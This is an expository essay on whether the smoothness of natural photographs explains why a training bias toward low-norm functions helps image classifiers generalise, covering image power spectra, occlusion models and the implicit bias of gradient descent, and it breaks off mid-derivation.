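# Smoothness of natural images and the preference for low-norm functions in image classification

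## What is the argument from smooth images to low-norm functions?

Image classification is the task of sorting pictures into fixed categories, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The best programs for this are mostly artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable coefficients, called parameters or weights. Training sets the parameters using pictures that people have labelled. The trained network is then judged by its generalisation, meaning its performance on pictures not used in training. Networks generalise much better than one would expect from classical statistics, and researchers still disagree about why.

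One proposed reason connects a fact about photographs with a claim about training. In a natural image, meaning a photograph of the world as opposed to noise or an arbitrary array of pixels, brightness usually changes little from one pixel to the next. Many researchers also hold that training favours low-norm functions, which are roughly functions with small coefficients. The philosophers of science Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, conjectured that the preference for low-norm functions helps networks generalise because it suits the smoothness of photographs. ("DNN" stands for deep neural network, a network with many layers.)

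### Images, classifiers and too many good fits

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An image is also a function that takes a row and a column and returns the brightness there. This function preserves information that the list leaves out about which pixels are neighbours.

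A classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones is a function that takes all 784 brightness values of an image and returns one label. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, where two images are close together when their pixel values nearly agree. The classifier assigns a label to every point, including those whose images look like static.

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which takes a few labelled examples at a time and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error on them. Large networks often have more parameters than there are examples, in which case the training data do not determine the function. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10. It labelled every training image correctly, and about 86 per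 cent of new images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again fitted every training image, but scored about 10 per cent on new images, the same as guessing among ten classes. The network could therefore also have fitted the true labels with a function that fails on new images, but training produced one that classified most of them correctly.

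*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) counts the functions that fit the training set perfectly, distinguishing them only by the labels they give to the test images. With ten classes and a hundred test images, there are 10 to the power 100 such functions. Only one labels every test image correctly, and most of the others generalise badly.

The learner therefore needs an inductive bias to choose among the functions that fit. Logic alone cannot supply this bias because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out, deduction forces no relationship between seen and unseen data. The bias can come from the network's architecture, the training method, the loss function or an explicit penalty (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, *Neural Redshift*, 2024). An earlier draft by Batterman and Woodward separates a "hard"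 bias, which excludes some functions entirely, from a "softer" one, which ranks the functions and uses the penalised ones only when the data demand it. A preference for low norms is a softer bias because the learner can still use a high-norm function, which random labels may well require.

### What "low norm" means

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The two most relevant here are the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, and the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Batterman and Woodward are referring to both norms when they describe low-norm functions as, roughly, those with "small" coefficients.

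Take an image with just three pixels, and a function that multiplies each pixel by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose there is one training example, the image (1, 1, 1), and the function should return 3 for it. Any three coefficients that sum to 3 fit this example perfectly. Three of the candidates are:

| Coefficients | Output on (1, 1, 1) | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Output on (1, 0.9, 1) |
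|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 2.9 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (10, −10, 3) | 3 | 14.46 | 23 | 4 |

These functions all fit the training example, but they give different outputs for the slightly different image in the last column. The function with the large coefficients fits the example because +10 and −10 cancel, and its output jumps from 3 to 4 when a single pixel changes by a tenth. A learner that minimises the ℓ2 norm would pick (1, 1, 1), but one that minimises the ℓ1 norm would not favour it over (3, 0, 0), because both have an ℓ1 norm of 3.

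Which function has the lowest norm also depends on how the functions are written down. Suppose the first pixel is measured in units ten times finer, so that the training image reads (10, 1, 1). The function that used only the first pixel now has coefficients (0.3, 0, 0), with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3. The function that used all three equally has coefficients (0.1, 1, 1), with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.42. The functions are the same as before, but the preference between them has reversed. An experiment in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) shows the same effect with curves. Two linear models, each with ten parameters, could express the same functions and were trained on the same four data points. In one model the slowly varying building blocks were large and the rapidly varying ones small, and it learned a slowly varying curve. In the other the sizes were reversed, and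 it learned a rapidly varying curve. A low norm goes with a gentle function only if the representation lets gentle functions have small coefficients.

### The argument

Batterman and Woodward start from a failure of statistical learning theory, the classical mathematical theory of generalisation. The theory limits how far performance on new data can fall below performance on the training data. This limit depends on the capacity of the class of functions the learner chooses from, meaning how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. Big networks have so much capacity that the limit is useless. Batterman and Woodward attribute the problem to the theory's allowing the data to follow any probability distribution, including ones that make learning hopeless, whereas photographs follow particular distributions that happen to make learning easier.

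A well-known answer comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), who proposed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the right function is the smoothest one that fits the data, as measured by a suitable norm, and that bigger models do better because they contain fits of smaller norm. (In their one-dimensional illustration, the norm fell from about 695 to about 159 as the number of features rose from 40 to 4,000.) They regard this as a form of Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. Batterman and Woodward find the account plausible but object that it does not explain why a preference for low norms "works", in the sense of picking functions that generalise, and they look for that explanation in the images.

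The complaint seems right. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reach it without relying on any view about photographs. Classical theory has theorems that link the low capacity of a class of functions to generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the low norm of a single function, and they argue that the word "simplicity" has hidden the lack of such a proof. They treat Batterman and Woodward's work as one way to fill this gap, using an assumption that holds for images and perhaps for some other kinds of data.

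Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Natural images are smooth within objects. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and the large jumps come at the edges of things.
2. Training selects low-norm functions from among those that fit the data.
3. Low-norm functions are smooth: they do not change much over small distances.
4. The match between smooth functions and smooth images makes the selected functions generalise.

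The premises are not equally well supported. For the first, Batterman and Woodward rely on the physicist Daniel Ruderman's measurements of photographs in the 1990s. For the second, they cite Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's study of the weights of trained networks. They state the third without deriving it. The explanation depends on the fourth, which they openly present as a guess, using the phrases "It is tempting to make the following connection" and "One may then conjecture". They also predict from it that networks should do worse on data without this smoothness, and they take networks' weak performance on tables of mixed data as a sign that the prediction holds.

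Their main thesis is that networks classify images by finding correlations among three or more pixels at a time, because relations between pairs of pixels can help to show where one object ends and another begins but cannot tell a dog from a cat. The smoothness argument is a smaller part of their work and takes up a few paragraphs near the end. They also expect functions that compute such correlations to be "quite complicated", which is in some tension with the conjecture. A complicated function can still have a low norm, so the main thesis doesn't contradict the conjecture, but it lends it little support.

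### Two kinds of smoothness

The difficulty lies between premise 1, which is about how brightness changes across a single picture, and premise 3, which is about how a classifier's output changes from one picture to another. Both changes can be called "smooth" over "small distances", but the distance in premise 1 is between pixels in one picture, while the distance in premise 3 is between whole pictures in the space of all possible images.

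Researchers who study networks with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into slow and fast oscillations, noticed early that "frequency" can mean two things. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them before reporting any results. Image frequency is the rate at which intensity changes across neighbouring pixels, so a uniform grey picture has only the lowest frequency and a sharp edge adds high ones. Response frequency is the rate at which the classifier's output changes as the intensity of a given pixel changes. The paper's findings concern only response frequency. The two are easy to confuse because both measure how fast outputs change with inputs, and for an image the inputs are pixel locations and the outputs are pixel values (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). The survey of earlier work in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency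 Components in GANs Training* (2021) reports a tendency to learn low frequencies first for both kinds of frequency, and the field uses one name for both tendencies.

Image smoothness is a property of a picture, and function smoothness is a property of a classifier. A classifier can be far from smooth even when the images it classifies are smooth, as an example with a row of four pixels shows. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the row (0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53) is very smooth. Suppose a classifier computes 100 × (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The result for this row is −2, so the classifier answers "dog". Brightening the first and third pixels by 0.01 and darkening the second and fourth by 0.01 gives (0.51, 0.50, 0.53, 0.52), which is still very smooth, and hardly anyone could see the difference. The result is now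 +2, so the classifier answers "cat".

Conversely, a classifier can be insensitive to small pixel changes even when the image is noisy. For example, a classifier might average the four pixels in the row (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) and answer "cat" if the average is above 0.4. The average is 0.5, and changing each pixel by up to 0.01 moves it by at most 0.01, so the answer stays the same.

Swapping the images over changes nothing. Both classifiers simply add up multiples of the pixels, so each is equally sensitive wherever one starts: a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the first by 4 and the second by no more than 0.01, on the smooth row and the noisy row alike. What sets the sensitivity is the norm. The first classifier's coefficients have an ℓ2 norm of 200 and the second's an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. For any function f of this linear kind, with coefficients a,

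|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖a‖ × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖a‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two images as lists of pixel values. So premise 3 is true for linear functions, if "smooth" means function smoothness. But the inequality holds for every pair of images, photographs or static, and it would hold just as well if someone rearranged the pixels. Image smoothness does not enter into it.

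A small change in Batterman and Woodward's wording suggests that they had conflated the smoothness of images with the smoothness of classifiers. In their earlier draft, low-norm functions do not show large changes over small distances. The later text adds "except at object boundaries". An object boundary is a place in a picture, where a function of position can jump. A classifier takes the whole picture as its input, so its domain contains no such place. The phrase may loosely refer to the boundaries between classes, where a classifier's answer does have to change, but it more naturally describes a smooth photograph than a smooth classifier.

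A linear classifier has one coefficient per pixel, so its coefficients can be displayed as an image. A low norm does not guarantee that this image is smooth. For example, the coefficients (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (¼, −¼, ¼, −¼) have the same ℓ2 norm, 0.5, and the same ℓ1 norm, 1, but the first set is constant while the second changes sign at every step.

The experiment with random labels shows that premise 4 also leaves out the relation between images and labels. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the network no longer generalised, even though the photographs were just as smooth and the network and training method were unchanged. Batterman and Woodward discuss this kind of result and suppose that random labels force the network into functions of higher norm. That is reasonable, but since the images were the same, the difference must have come from their relation to the labels.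 So a preference for low norms has to match the labelling rule, the function that takes each photograph to its correct class.

Teney and colleagues found the same dependence in a task without images. Their inputs were lists of whole numbers, and the label depended on where the sum of the list fell in a repeating cycle. An ordinary network learned the task when the cycle was longest. With shorter cycles, where the label flips more often as the sum grows, it could reach perfect accuracy on the training data but failed on new lists. Some networks tuned to favour rapidly varying functions learned all the versions. These results did not depend on whether neighbouring entries in a list were similar.

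None of this refutes the conjecture. Image smoothness and function smoothness are different properties, but the smoothness of photographs could still affect which classifiers have a low norm and get the labels right. The four-pixel row suggests how. On (0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53) the even coefficients return 0.515 and the alternating ones return −0.005, because a smooth picture contains very little of the alternating pattern. A classifier would need much larger coefficients to base a decision on that pattern. Does the smoothness of photographs, then, give the correct labelling rule a low norm? If so, is that because the classes differ in the broad, slowly varying part of the picture, or for some reason unrelated to which pixels are neighbours?

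## How smooth are natural photographs, and why?

Premise 1, the claim that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, is well supported, although "smooth" describes the findings only loosely. Much of the evidence comes from researchers studying eyes and brains rather than artificial networks.

### Three measures of one property

Ruderman worked with contrast instead of raw brightness. The contrast φ of a pixel is the logarithm of its brightness minus the average log brightness of its image. Two functions describe how alike two points are when they lie a distance x apart. The correlation function C(x) is the average product of their contrasts, and the difference function D(x) is the average squared difference between their contrasts. Both averages are taken over all positions, directions and images in the collection.

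Take a row of eight pixels with contrasts +1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, and treat the last pixel as a neighbour of the first. Six of the eight neighbouring pairs match and two do not, so C(1) = (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5 and D(1) = (2 × 4)/8 = 1. Now put the same eight values in alternating order. Every neighbouring pair disagrees, so C(1) drops to −1 and D(1) rises to 4. Multiplying out (a − b)² shows that the two functions are tied together:

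D(x) = 2C(0) − 2C(x),

where C(0) is the variance of the contrast.

The power spectrum S(k) is a third measure. Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness, and S(k) is the average squared amplitude of the waves with spatial frequency k. In the first row above, a wave with one cycle across the row carries 85 per cent of the variance, and a wave with three cycles carries the rest. The alternating row has all its variance at four cycles, the highest frequency that eight pixels can represent. S is the Fourier transform of C, so each determines the other. Strong correlation between neighbouring pixels corresponds to a concentration of power at low frequencies.

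### What the photographs show

In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, Field (1987) tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do by studying the scenes that eyes encounter. Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads, and found that power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, S(k) ~ 1/k². The sample is very small, and Field warned that it might be biased.

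In 1994 Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, reported on 70 photographs of a New Jersey wood in springtime. They took 45 with a wide lens and 25 with a long one, always of distant objects. Over a range of frequencies of about 300 to 1, the spectrum followed

S(k) = A / k^(2−η), with η = 0.19 ± 0.01,

where A sets the overall amount of contrast. The exponent is therefore 1.81.

A power law has no preferred scale, and Ruderman and Bialek tested directly whether their images have one. They averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, then in larger blocks up to 32 by 32, and plotted a histogram of the contrasts for each block size. After they rescaled the histograms to the same width, all of them had the same shape. If pixels were independent, averages of a thousand of them would follow the Gaussian bell curve almost perfectly, but the histograms had much heavier tails even for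 the largest blocks. The exponent, η = 0.19, also implies that correlations extend over long distances. With this exponent, averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 only halves the variance, whereas it would cut the variance of independent pixels by a factor of 1,024.

The exponent varies between collections. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, measured 2.46 for ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. The spectrum was almost perfectly straight on logarithmic axes over the range they fitted, which excluded the lowest frequencies and everything above a quarter of the maximum. The exponent fell to 1.48 for a version of ImageNet recorded with an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so records nothing from uniform areas. For ordinary photographs, *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001) gives a usual range of 1.5 to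 3, with a mean near 2. The woodland and ImageNet figures both fall within that range. Some of the gap between them may come from subject matter, since Ruderman and Bialek kept nearby objects out of view and ImageNet is full of them.

### Objects in front of objects

Ruderman's 1997 paper *Origins of scaling in natural images*, on which Batterman and Woodward rely, attributes the spectrum's power law to the world being made of separate objects that hide one another.

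Ruderman began by sorting pairs of points according to whether they lie on the same object. If P_same(x) is the probability that two points a distance x apart do, then

D(x) = P_same(x) D_same(x) + [1 − P_same(x)] D_diff(x),

where D_same and D_diff are the average squared differences for pairs on the same object and on different objects. To measure these, Ruderman had to divide the photographs into objects by hand: the stream, the rocks, the riverbank, a log. Leaves counted as parts of their tree. Ruderman admitted that there is no wholly objective way of doing this.

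Next comes a simplified world. Someone walks over an infinite plane, repeatedly picks a cardboard shape at random, paints it a single random shade of grey and drops it at a random spot. Later pieces cover earlier ones. (Mathematicians call this the dead leaves model.) Two points on the same piece have identical contrast, and two points on different pieces have unrelated contrasts, whose product averages zero. So

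C(x) = C₀ P_same(x),

where C₀ is the correlation within a piece. The problem is now one of geometry.

To find P_same, look down on the finished pile and pick two points a distance x apart. Go down through the pieces from the top until you reach the first one that covers at least one of the points. If it covers both, the points show the same object. If it covers only one, the other point must show some piece further down, so the objects differ. Let p₂(x) be the probability that a dropped piece covers both points, and p₁(x) the probability that it covers exactly one. Then

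P_same(x) = p₂(x) / [p₁(x) + p₂(x)].

Suppose every piece is a square of side s and the line between the two points is parallel to a side. Then p₂ is proportional to s(s − x) and p₁ to 2sx, which gives P_same = (s − x)/(s + x). With s = 10, the probability is 0.82 at a distance of 1, 0.33 at a distance of 5, and zero at a distance of 10. Because the pieces are all the same size, the correlation has a definite range, which would change if we zoomed in or out, so it does not follow a power law.

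With many sizes, p₁ and p₂ become averages over the sizes. If the number of squares of side s falls as 1/s^(3+η), then p₂(x) is proportional to 1/x^η for distances between the smallest and the largest square. At distances well above the smallest square, P_same approaches the same law, though slowly when η is as small as 0.19. In two dimensions, a correlation that falls as 1/x^η corresponds to a spectrum of 1/k^(2−η), the form Ruderman and Bialek measured. Ruderman concluded that the power law in the spectrum comes from a power law in the apparent sizes of objects, which depend on both their real sizes and their distances. Distance alone can produce such a law. If objects of one real size were spread evenly over flat ground, the number at distance z would grow in proportion to z while their apparent size shrank as 1/z, so a count of apparent sizes would fall as 1/s³, ignoring objects hidden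 behind others.

Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, reached the same cubic law by a different argument. They required every statistic of the collage, not just pairwise correlations, to stay the same under magnification, and showed that the number of pieces of radius r must then fall as 1/r³. The law cannot hold at all sizes, because microscopic pieces would cover the whole picture if there were no smallest size, and a single piece would almost always fill it if there were no largest. For discs with radii between 1/8 and 2,048 units, they found that C(x) is close to −0.33 + 0.91/x^0.14. An exponent of 0.14 corresponds to a power spectrum of about 1/k^1.86, close to the woodland's 1.81. They also compared slightly blurred collages with two large databases of photographs, and found good agreement on the spread of differences between adjacent pixels and on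 several statistics that involve more than two pixels. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) uses the collage to calculate the probability that two bits of edge belong to the same outline. The results matched photographs once the calculation took account of which object was in front.

An experiment by Ruderman suggests that shading within objects has little effect on the spectrum. Ruderman made each pixel of the woodland photographs black if its contrast was below zero and white if it was above. This removed all gradual shading and left flat regions with sharp borders, but η rose only from 0.19 to 0.20.

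The disputed part of the account is the distribution of object sizes. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* agrees that overlapping objects produce the scaling but argues that many different size distributions would do. The spectrum of a single region of constant brightness is flat at frequencies too low to resolve the region and falls as 1/k³ at much higher frequencies. The slope for a whole image is a weighted mean of the slopes for its regions, so it should lie between these extremes. This explains an average exponent near 2 with few assumptions. A slope that stays constant over a 300-fold range of frequencies is harder to explain and still seems to require objects with a comparably wide range of sizes.

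### Smoothness from zooming out

Ruderman's account depends on what the world contains. Photographs might be smooth because the world is, because lenses blur the image, or because people choose smooth things to photograph. To establish a baseline before crediting any of these explanations, Feige (2014), in *Why are images smooth?*, asked how much smoothness would remain if the world could contain anything.

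Feige models the environment as a very large grid of cells, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The grid may be pure noise. A camera picks a random location and one of k equally likely zoom levels. At level 0 each pixel records one cell, and each further level doubles the width of the block of cells that a pixel averages. Feige proved that the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels, averaged over all the photographs this camera could take, is at most 1/k. If subjects range from a centimetre to ten kilometres across, there are about 20 doublings, so the bound is about 0.05. For independent pixels distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean squared difference would be about 0.17.

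The proof uses the fact that the differences between neighbouring blocks at each zoom level account for a separate part of the grid's variance. Values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which limits the sum of the mean squared differences over all k levels to 1. Their average over the levels is therefore at most 1/k. A checkerboard of single black and white cells reaches the limit of 1, because neighbouring pixels differ by 1 at the finest level and the picture is uniformly grey at every coarser level.

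The checkerboard also shows that the theorem guarantees small differences between neighbouring pixels, but not that neighbours are more alike than distant pixels. A uniformly grey picture has no differences at any distance. If the grid is noise, zooming out shrinks all the differences together, so neighbouring pixels remain no more alike than pixels at opposite corners. In the notation above, D(1) becomes small while C(1) stays at zero. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are much more alike than distant ones, and block averaging leaves most of the contrast in place. Feige defined a separate quantity to capture this difference, the ratio of the mean squared difference between all pairs of pixels to that between neighbours. With 20 zoom levels and images about a thousand pixels wide, some environments reach a mean squared difference of 0.25 over all pairs, while that between neighbours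 cannot exceed 0.05. The theorem does not force any environment to have this gap, but Ruderman's objects explain why photographs do.

Feige also assumed that photographers favour no zoom level and choose locations without regard to what is there. Photographers probably break both assumptions. If people mostly photographed things at one scale, a world with a checkerboard at that scale would yield very rough pictures. So the bound is best read as Feige proposed, as an amount of smoothness to subtract before attributing the rest to the physical world.

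### Edges at every scale

Overlapping objects make neighbouring pixels similar, but they also fill the picture with sudden jumps. How much do the jumps matter?

If the power spectrum is exactly 1/k², every octave (a doubling of frequency) holds the same variance. The waves with frequencies between k and 2k fill a ring in the frequency plane whose area grows as k², while the power of each wave falls as 1/k². The fine detail between 64 and 128 cycles across the picture therefore varies as much as the broad layout between one and two cycles. Fine detail contributes much more to steepness. The squared gradient of a wave is proportional to its power times k², so each octave adds four times as much to the mean squared gradient as the octave below it, and the finest octave the camera resolves supplies three quarters of the total. With ImageNet's exponent of 2.46, the finest octave would supply about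 two thirds if the power law held up to the highest frequencies.

In mathematics, a function is smooth if it looks flat when you zoom in. The size of a photograph's gradient depends mostly on the camera's resolution. The table shows how three kinds of picture change when the spacing between pixels halves. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, scaled so that it measures the length of the edges weighted by their height.

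| Picture | Mean squared difference between neighbours | Mean squared gradient | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual shading, no edges | falls to a quarter | unchanged | unchanged |
| Flat objects of one size, sharp edges | falls to a half | doubles | unchanged |
| Objects of every size, exact 1/k² spectrum | unchanged | quadruples | doubles |

Only the first kind is smooth in the mathematical sense. In the second, finer pixels make it less likely that a given pair straddles an edge, but the edges themselves stay just as sharp. In the third, each increase in resolution reveals enough new edges to keep the number per pixel the same. An exponent of 2.46 falls between the second and third rows, so halving the spacing would reduce the mean squared difference by about 27 per cent. The law must break down at fine enough scales, because lenses blur and objects have a smallest size.

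Batterman and Woodward note that smoothness broken by edges does not produce a power law unless the mixture also looks the same at every scale. They then describe photographs as well approximated by "concatenations of low-norm functions", one for each smooth region. But if edges occur at every scale, the number of regions keeps growing with the resolution, and the description becomes less and less compact.

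Premise 1 is right that most neighbouring pixels are alike, but the minority of pairs at edges set the size of D(x). In the collage of Lee and colleagues, two points one unit apart, which is eight times the radius of the smallest disc, lie on the same piece roughly 58 per cent of the time and so do not differ at all. The other 42 per cent of pairs differ as much, on average, as two points chosen from anywhere in the picture. The mean squared difference over all pairs is about 0.84 times the variance. D(x) depends only on this average, so it could be the same for a picture in which nearly every pair differed by a moderate amount.

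### From frequencies to ranked variances

Theories of learning describe a dataset by its covariance spectrum and seldom mention spatial frequency. They treat each image as a point in the space of all images. The spectrum is a list of variances in decreasing order, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on. The first is the variance along the direction in which the images vary most, and each later one is the variance along the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier directions.

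The power spectrum nearly determines this list if the statistics are the same everywhere in the picture, so that two neighbouring pixels on the left correlate as strongly as two on the right. In large images with this property, the principal directions are the waves, and the variance along each is its power. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) tested whether this holds for images as small as CIFAR-10's. Across all 50,000 images, they found that the strengths of different waves are nearly uncorrelated, as the theory predicts.

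It remains to count the waves. A wave in a picture has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, and the number of whole-number pairs within a distance k of zero is about πk². The wave with frequency k therefore has a rank i of about πk², and k grows as the square root of i. A power spectrum S(k) ~ k^(−β) becomes

λ_i ~ i^(−β/2).

Doubling the frequency quadruples the rank, so the exponent with which variance falls with rank is half the exponent with which power falls with frequency. The next table shows the result for a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale picture, which has 1,024 directions, assuming that the power law holds throughout.

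| Exponent β of the power spectrum | Ranked variances fall as | Share of variance in the top ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent pixels) | constant | 1% |
| 1.81 (New Jersey woodland) | i^(−0.91) | 31% |
| 2 | i^(−1) | 39% |
| 2.46 (ImageNet) | i^(−1.23) | 59% |
| 3 (flat region, high frequencies) | i^(−1.5) | 78% |

Small differences in the exponent make a large difference to how concentrated the variance is. The variances of individual pixels don't reveal this concentration. Maillard and Goldt (2026) found in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* that the ranked variances fell roughly as a power law, both for patches from ImageNet and for CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, while the variances of the individual pixels were all about the same.

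Batterman and Woodward's evidence on standard datasets comes from Levi and Oz, who computed covariance spectra for collections including MNIST, FMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Levi and Oz found a few large variances, then a long stretch in which the i-th variance falls as i^(−1−α), then a tail of very small ones. In every dataset α was at most 1/2. Since 1 + α equals β/2 by the conversion above, this limit corresponds to a power spectrum no steeper than 1/k³, the slope for a flat region with sharp borders.

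Batterman and Woodward say that this result "corresponds precisely" to Ruderman's, and treat α as the counterpart of η. But α = −η/2, so the two have opposite signs. Woodland images with η = 0.19 have an α of about −0.1, so their ranked variances fall more slowly than 1/i. ImageNet's exponent of 2.46 gives an α of 0.23. The conversion is also doubtful for MNIST, where each digit sits in the middle of a blank frame and the statistics clearly vary with position.

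Scrambling the pixels of every image in a dataset with the same random permutation leaves the ranked variances unchanged, because it only relabels the dimensions. But the pictures now look like static, and neighbouring pixels are no longer alike. A steep covariance spectrum therefore does not require smooth images, although smoothness combined with statistics that are the same everywhere does produce one. How the ranked variances affect a learner is a separate question from which pixels are neighbours.

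### A power law does not rule out a Gaussian

In a Gaussian distribution, all correlations among three or more pixels follow from the averages and pairwise correlations. Batterman and Woodward's main thesis depends on correlations that do not follow from these, so they try to show that photographs are not Gaussian. Two of their inferences to this conclusion fail.

A Gaussian picture can have any power spectrum, so η = 0.19 does not reveal structure that Gaussian distributions lack, contrary to what they write. You can make a Gaussian picture with η = 0.19 by giving every frequency a sine wave and a cosine wave, drawing the strength of each from a bell curve with variance A/k^(2−η), and adding up the waves. Every pixel, and every weighted sum of pixels, then follows a Gaussian distribution. An exponent of exactly 2 does not indicate a Gaussian either, since a collage of flat discs can come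 very close to it.

The other concerns the covariance spectrum. Levi and Oz compared the datasets with uncorrelated Gaussian random data, whose spectrum was flat. The contrast shows that pixels in the datasets are correlated. Batterman and Woodward take it as a sign that classification needs statistics beyond averages and pairwise correlations, but a covariance spectrum records only pairwise relations, so it could not have revealed anything of higher order. Levi and Oz also generated Gaussian data with correlations, and its spectrum followed the same line as that of the real datasets. Batterman and Woodward report this result but do not conclude from it that pairwise correlations explain the contrast.

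Their conclusion is still true, and there is good evidence for it elsewhere. Ruderman and Bialek found heavy tails in the contrasts of the woodland photographs, and these remained after block averaging. A single Gaussian distribution cannot produce such tails. Their histograms of gradients also departed from the Gaussian prediction. Lee and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that the response of almost any simple filter to almost any collection of photographs has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Maillard and Goldt separated the two kinds of structure on a single dataset by randomising the phases of the face photographs, which moves each wave to a random position and keeps its strength. The covariance spectrum kept its power law, but the structure that linked different waves disappeared.

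This matters for premise 1 because C(x), D(x) and S(k) are all pairwise measures. Lee and colleagues show two computer-generated images side by side, both approximately scale-invariant. One is a collage of discs with clear borders, and the other is a Gaussian image without objects or borders. The Gaussian image can be just as smooth as the collage by the measures Ruderman used to establish that photographs are smooth.

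## Do trained networks prefer low-norm functions, and are those functions smooth?

Premise 2 of Batterman and Woodward's argument is that training selects low-norm functions, and premise 3 is that these functions are smooth. Both are provable for linear models that start training from zero. For the networks people use on photographs, premise 3 holds only as a loose inequality, and premise 2 holds in some settings but not others.

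### Gradient descent on a linear model

Suppose a linear model has two coefficients, w₁ and w₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. Any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example exactly, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Which of the exact fits does it reach?

The squared error is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², and its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input (1, 2), so every step is along (1, 2). Starting at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the coefficients move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and approach (1, 2). Every exact fit has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t. Because (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), its squared ℓ2 norm is 5 + 5t². Gradient descent converges to the fit with t = 0, which has the smallest norm.

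The result depends on the starting point. From (2, −1) the model's output is also 0, so gradient descent takes the same steps as before and ends at (3, 1), whose norm is 3.16 instead of 2.24. In general, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to where it began. Real networks begin with random weights, because a network whose weights are all zero cannot start learning.

The argument for many examples is the same. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets as a list y. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so if the coefficients start at zero, the result is w = Xᵀα for some list of numbers α. If w fits the targets exactly and v is any other exact fit, then X(v − w) = 0, so (v − w)·w = (X(v − w))·α = 0. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖², so v has a larger norm than w. The proof holds for any inputs, including photographs,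 static and photographs with their pixels shuffled.

The proof assumes squared error, but people usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the outputs get larger. Once a linear model separates the classes, doubling its coefficients reduces the loss further, so the norm keeps growing as training continues. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the coefficients still converges to that of the least-norm model among those that classify every training example with at least a fixed margin. For these classifiers, "low norm" therefore has to mean low relative to the margin.

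### Kernel methods

A kernel method is a linear model on a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x) computed from each image x. It never needs the list itself, only the similarity k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) between pairs of images. Gradient descent from zero gives

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x), with Kα = y,

where K is the table of similarities between the n training images. The kernel norm of f is the smallest ℓ2 norm of any feature coefficients that produce f. The proof above applies unchanged, so training selects the exact fit with the least kernel norm, and its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y.

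Zhang and colleagues solved this system for all of MNIST. The table K took up 30 gigabytes, solving the system took less than three minutes, and the classifier got 1.2 per cent of new digits wrong. Adding an explicit penalty did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, the same method with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels got 46 per cent wrong, against about 14 per cent for their convolutional network. An exact preference for low norm therefore works very well on digits but poorly on photographs when the kernel compares images pixel by pixel.

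### How a norm limits change

For kernel methods, premise 3 takes one line to prove. Since f(x) = w·φ(x), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |w·(φ(x) − φ(x′))| ≤ ‖f‖ × d(x, x′),

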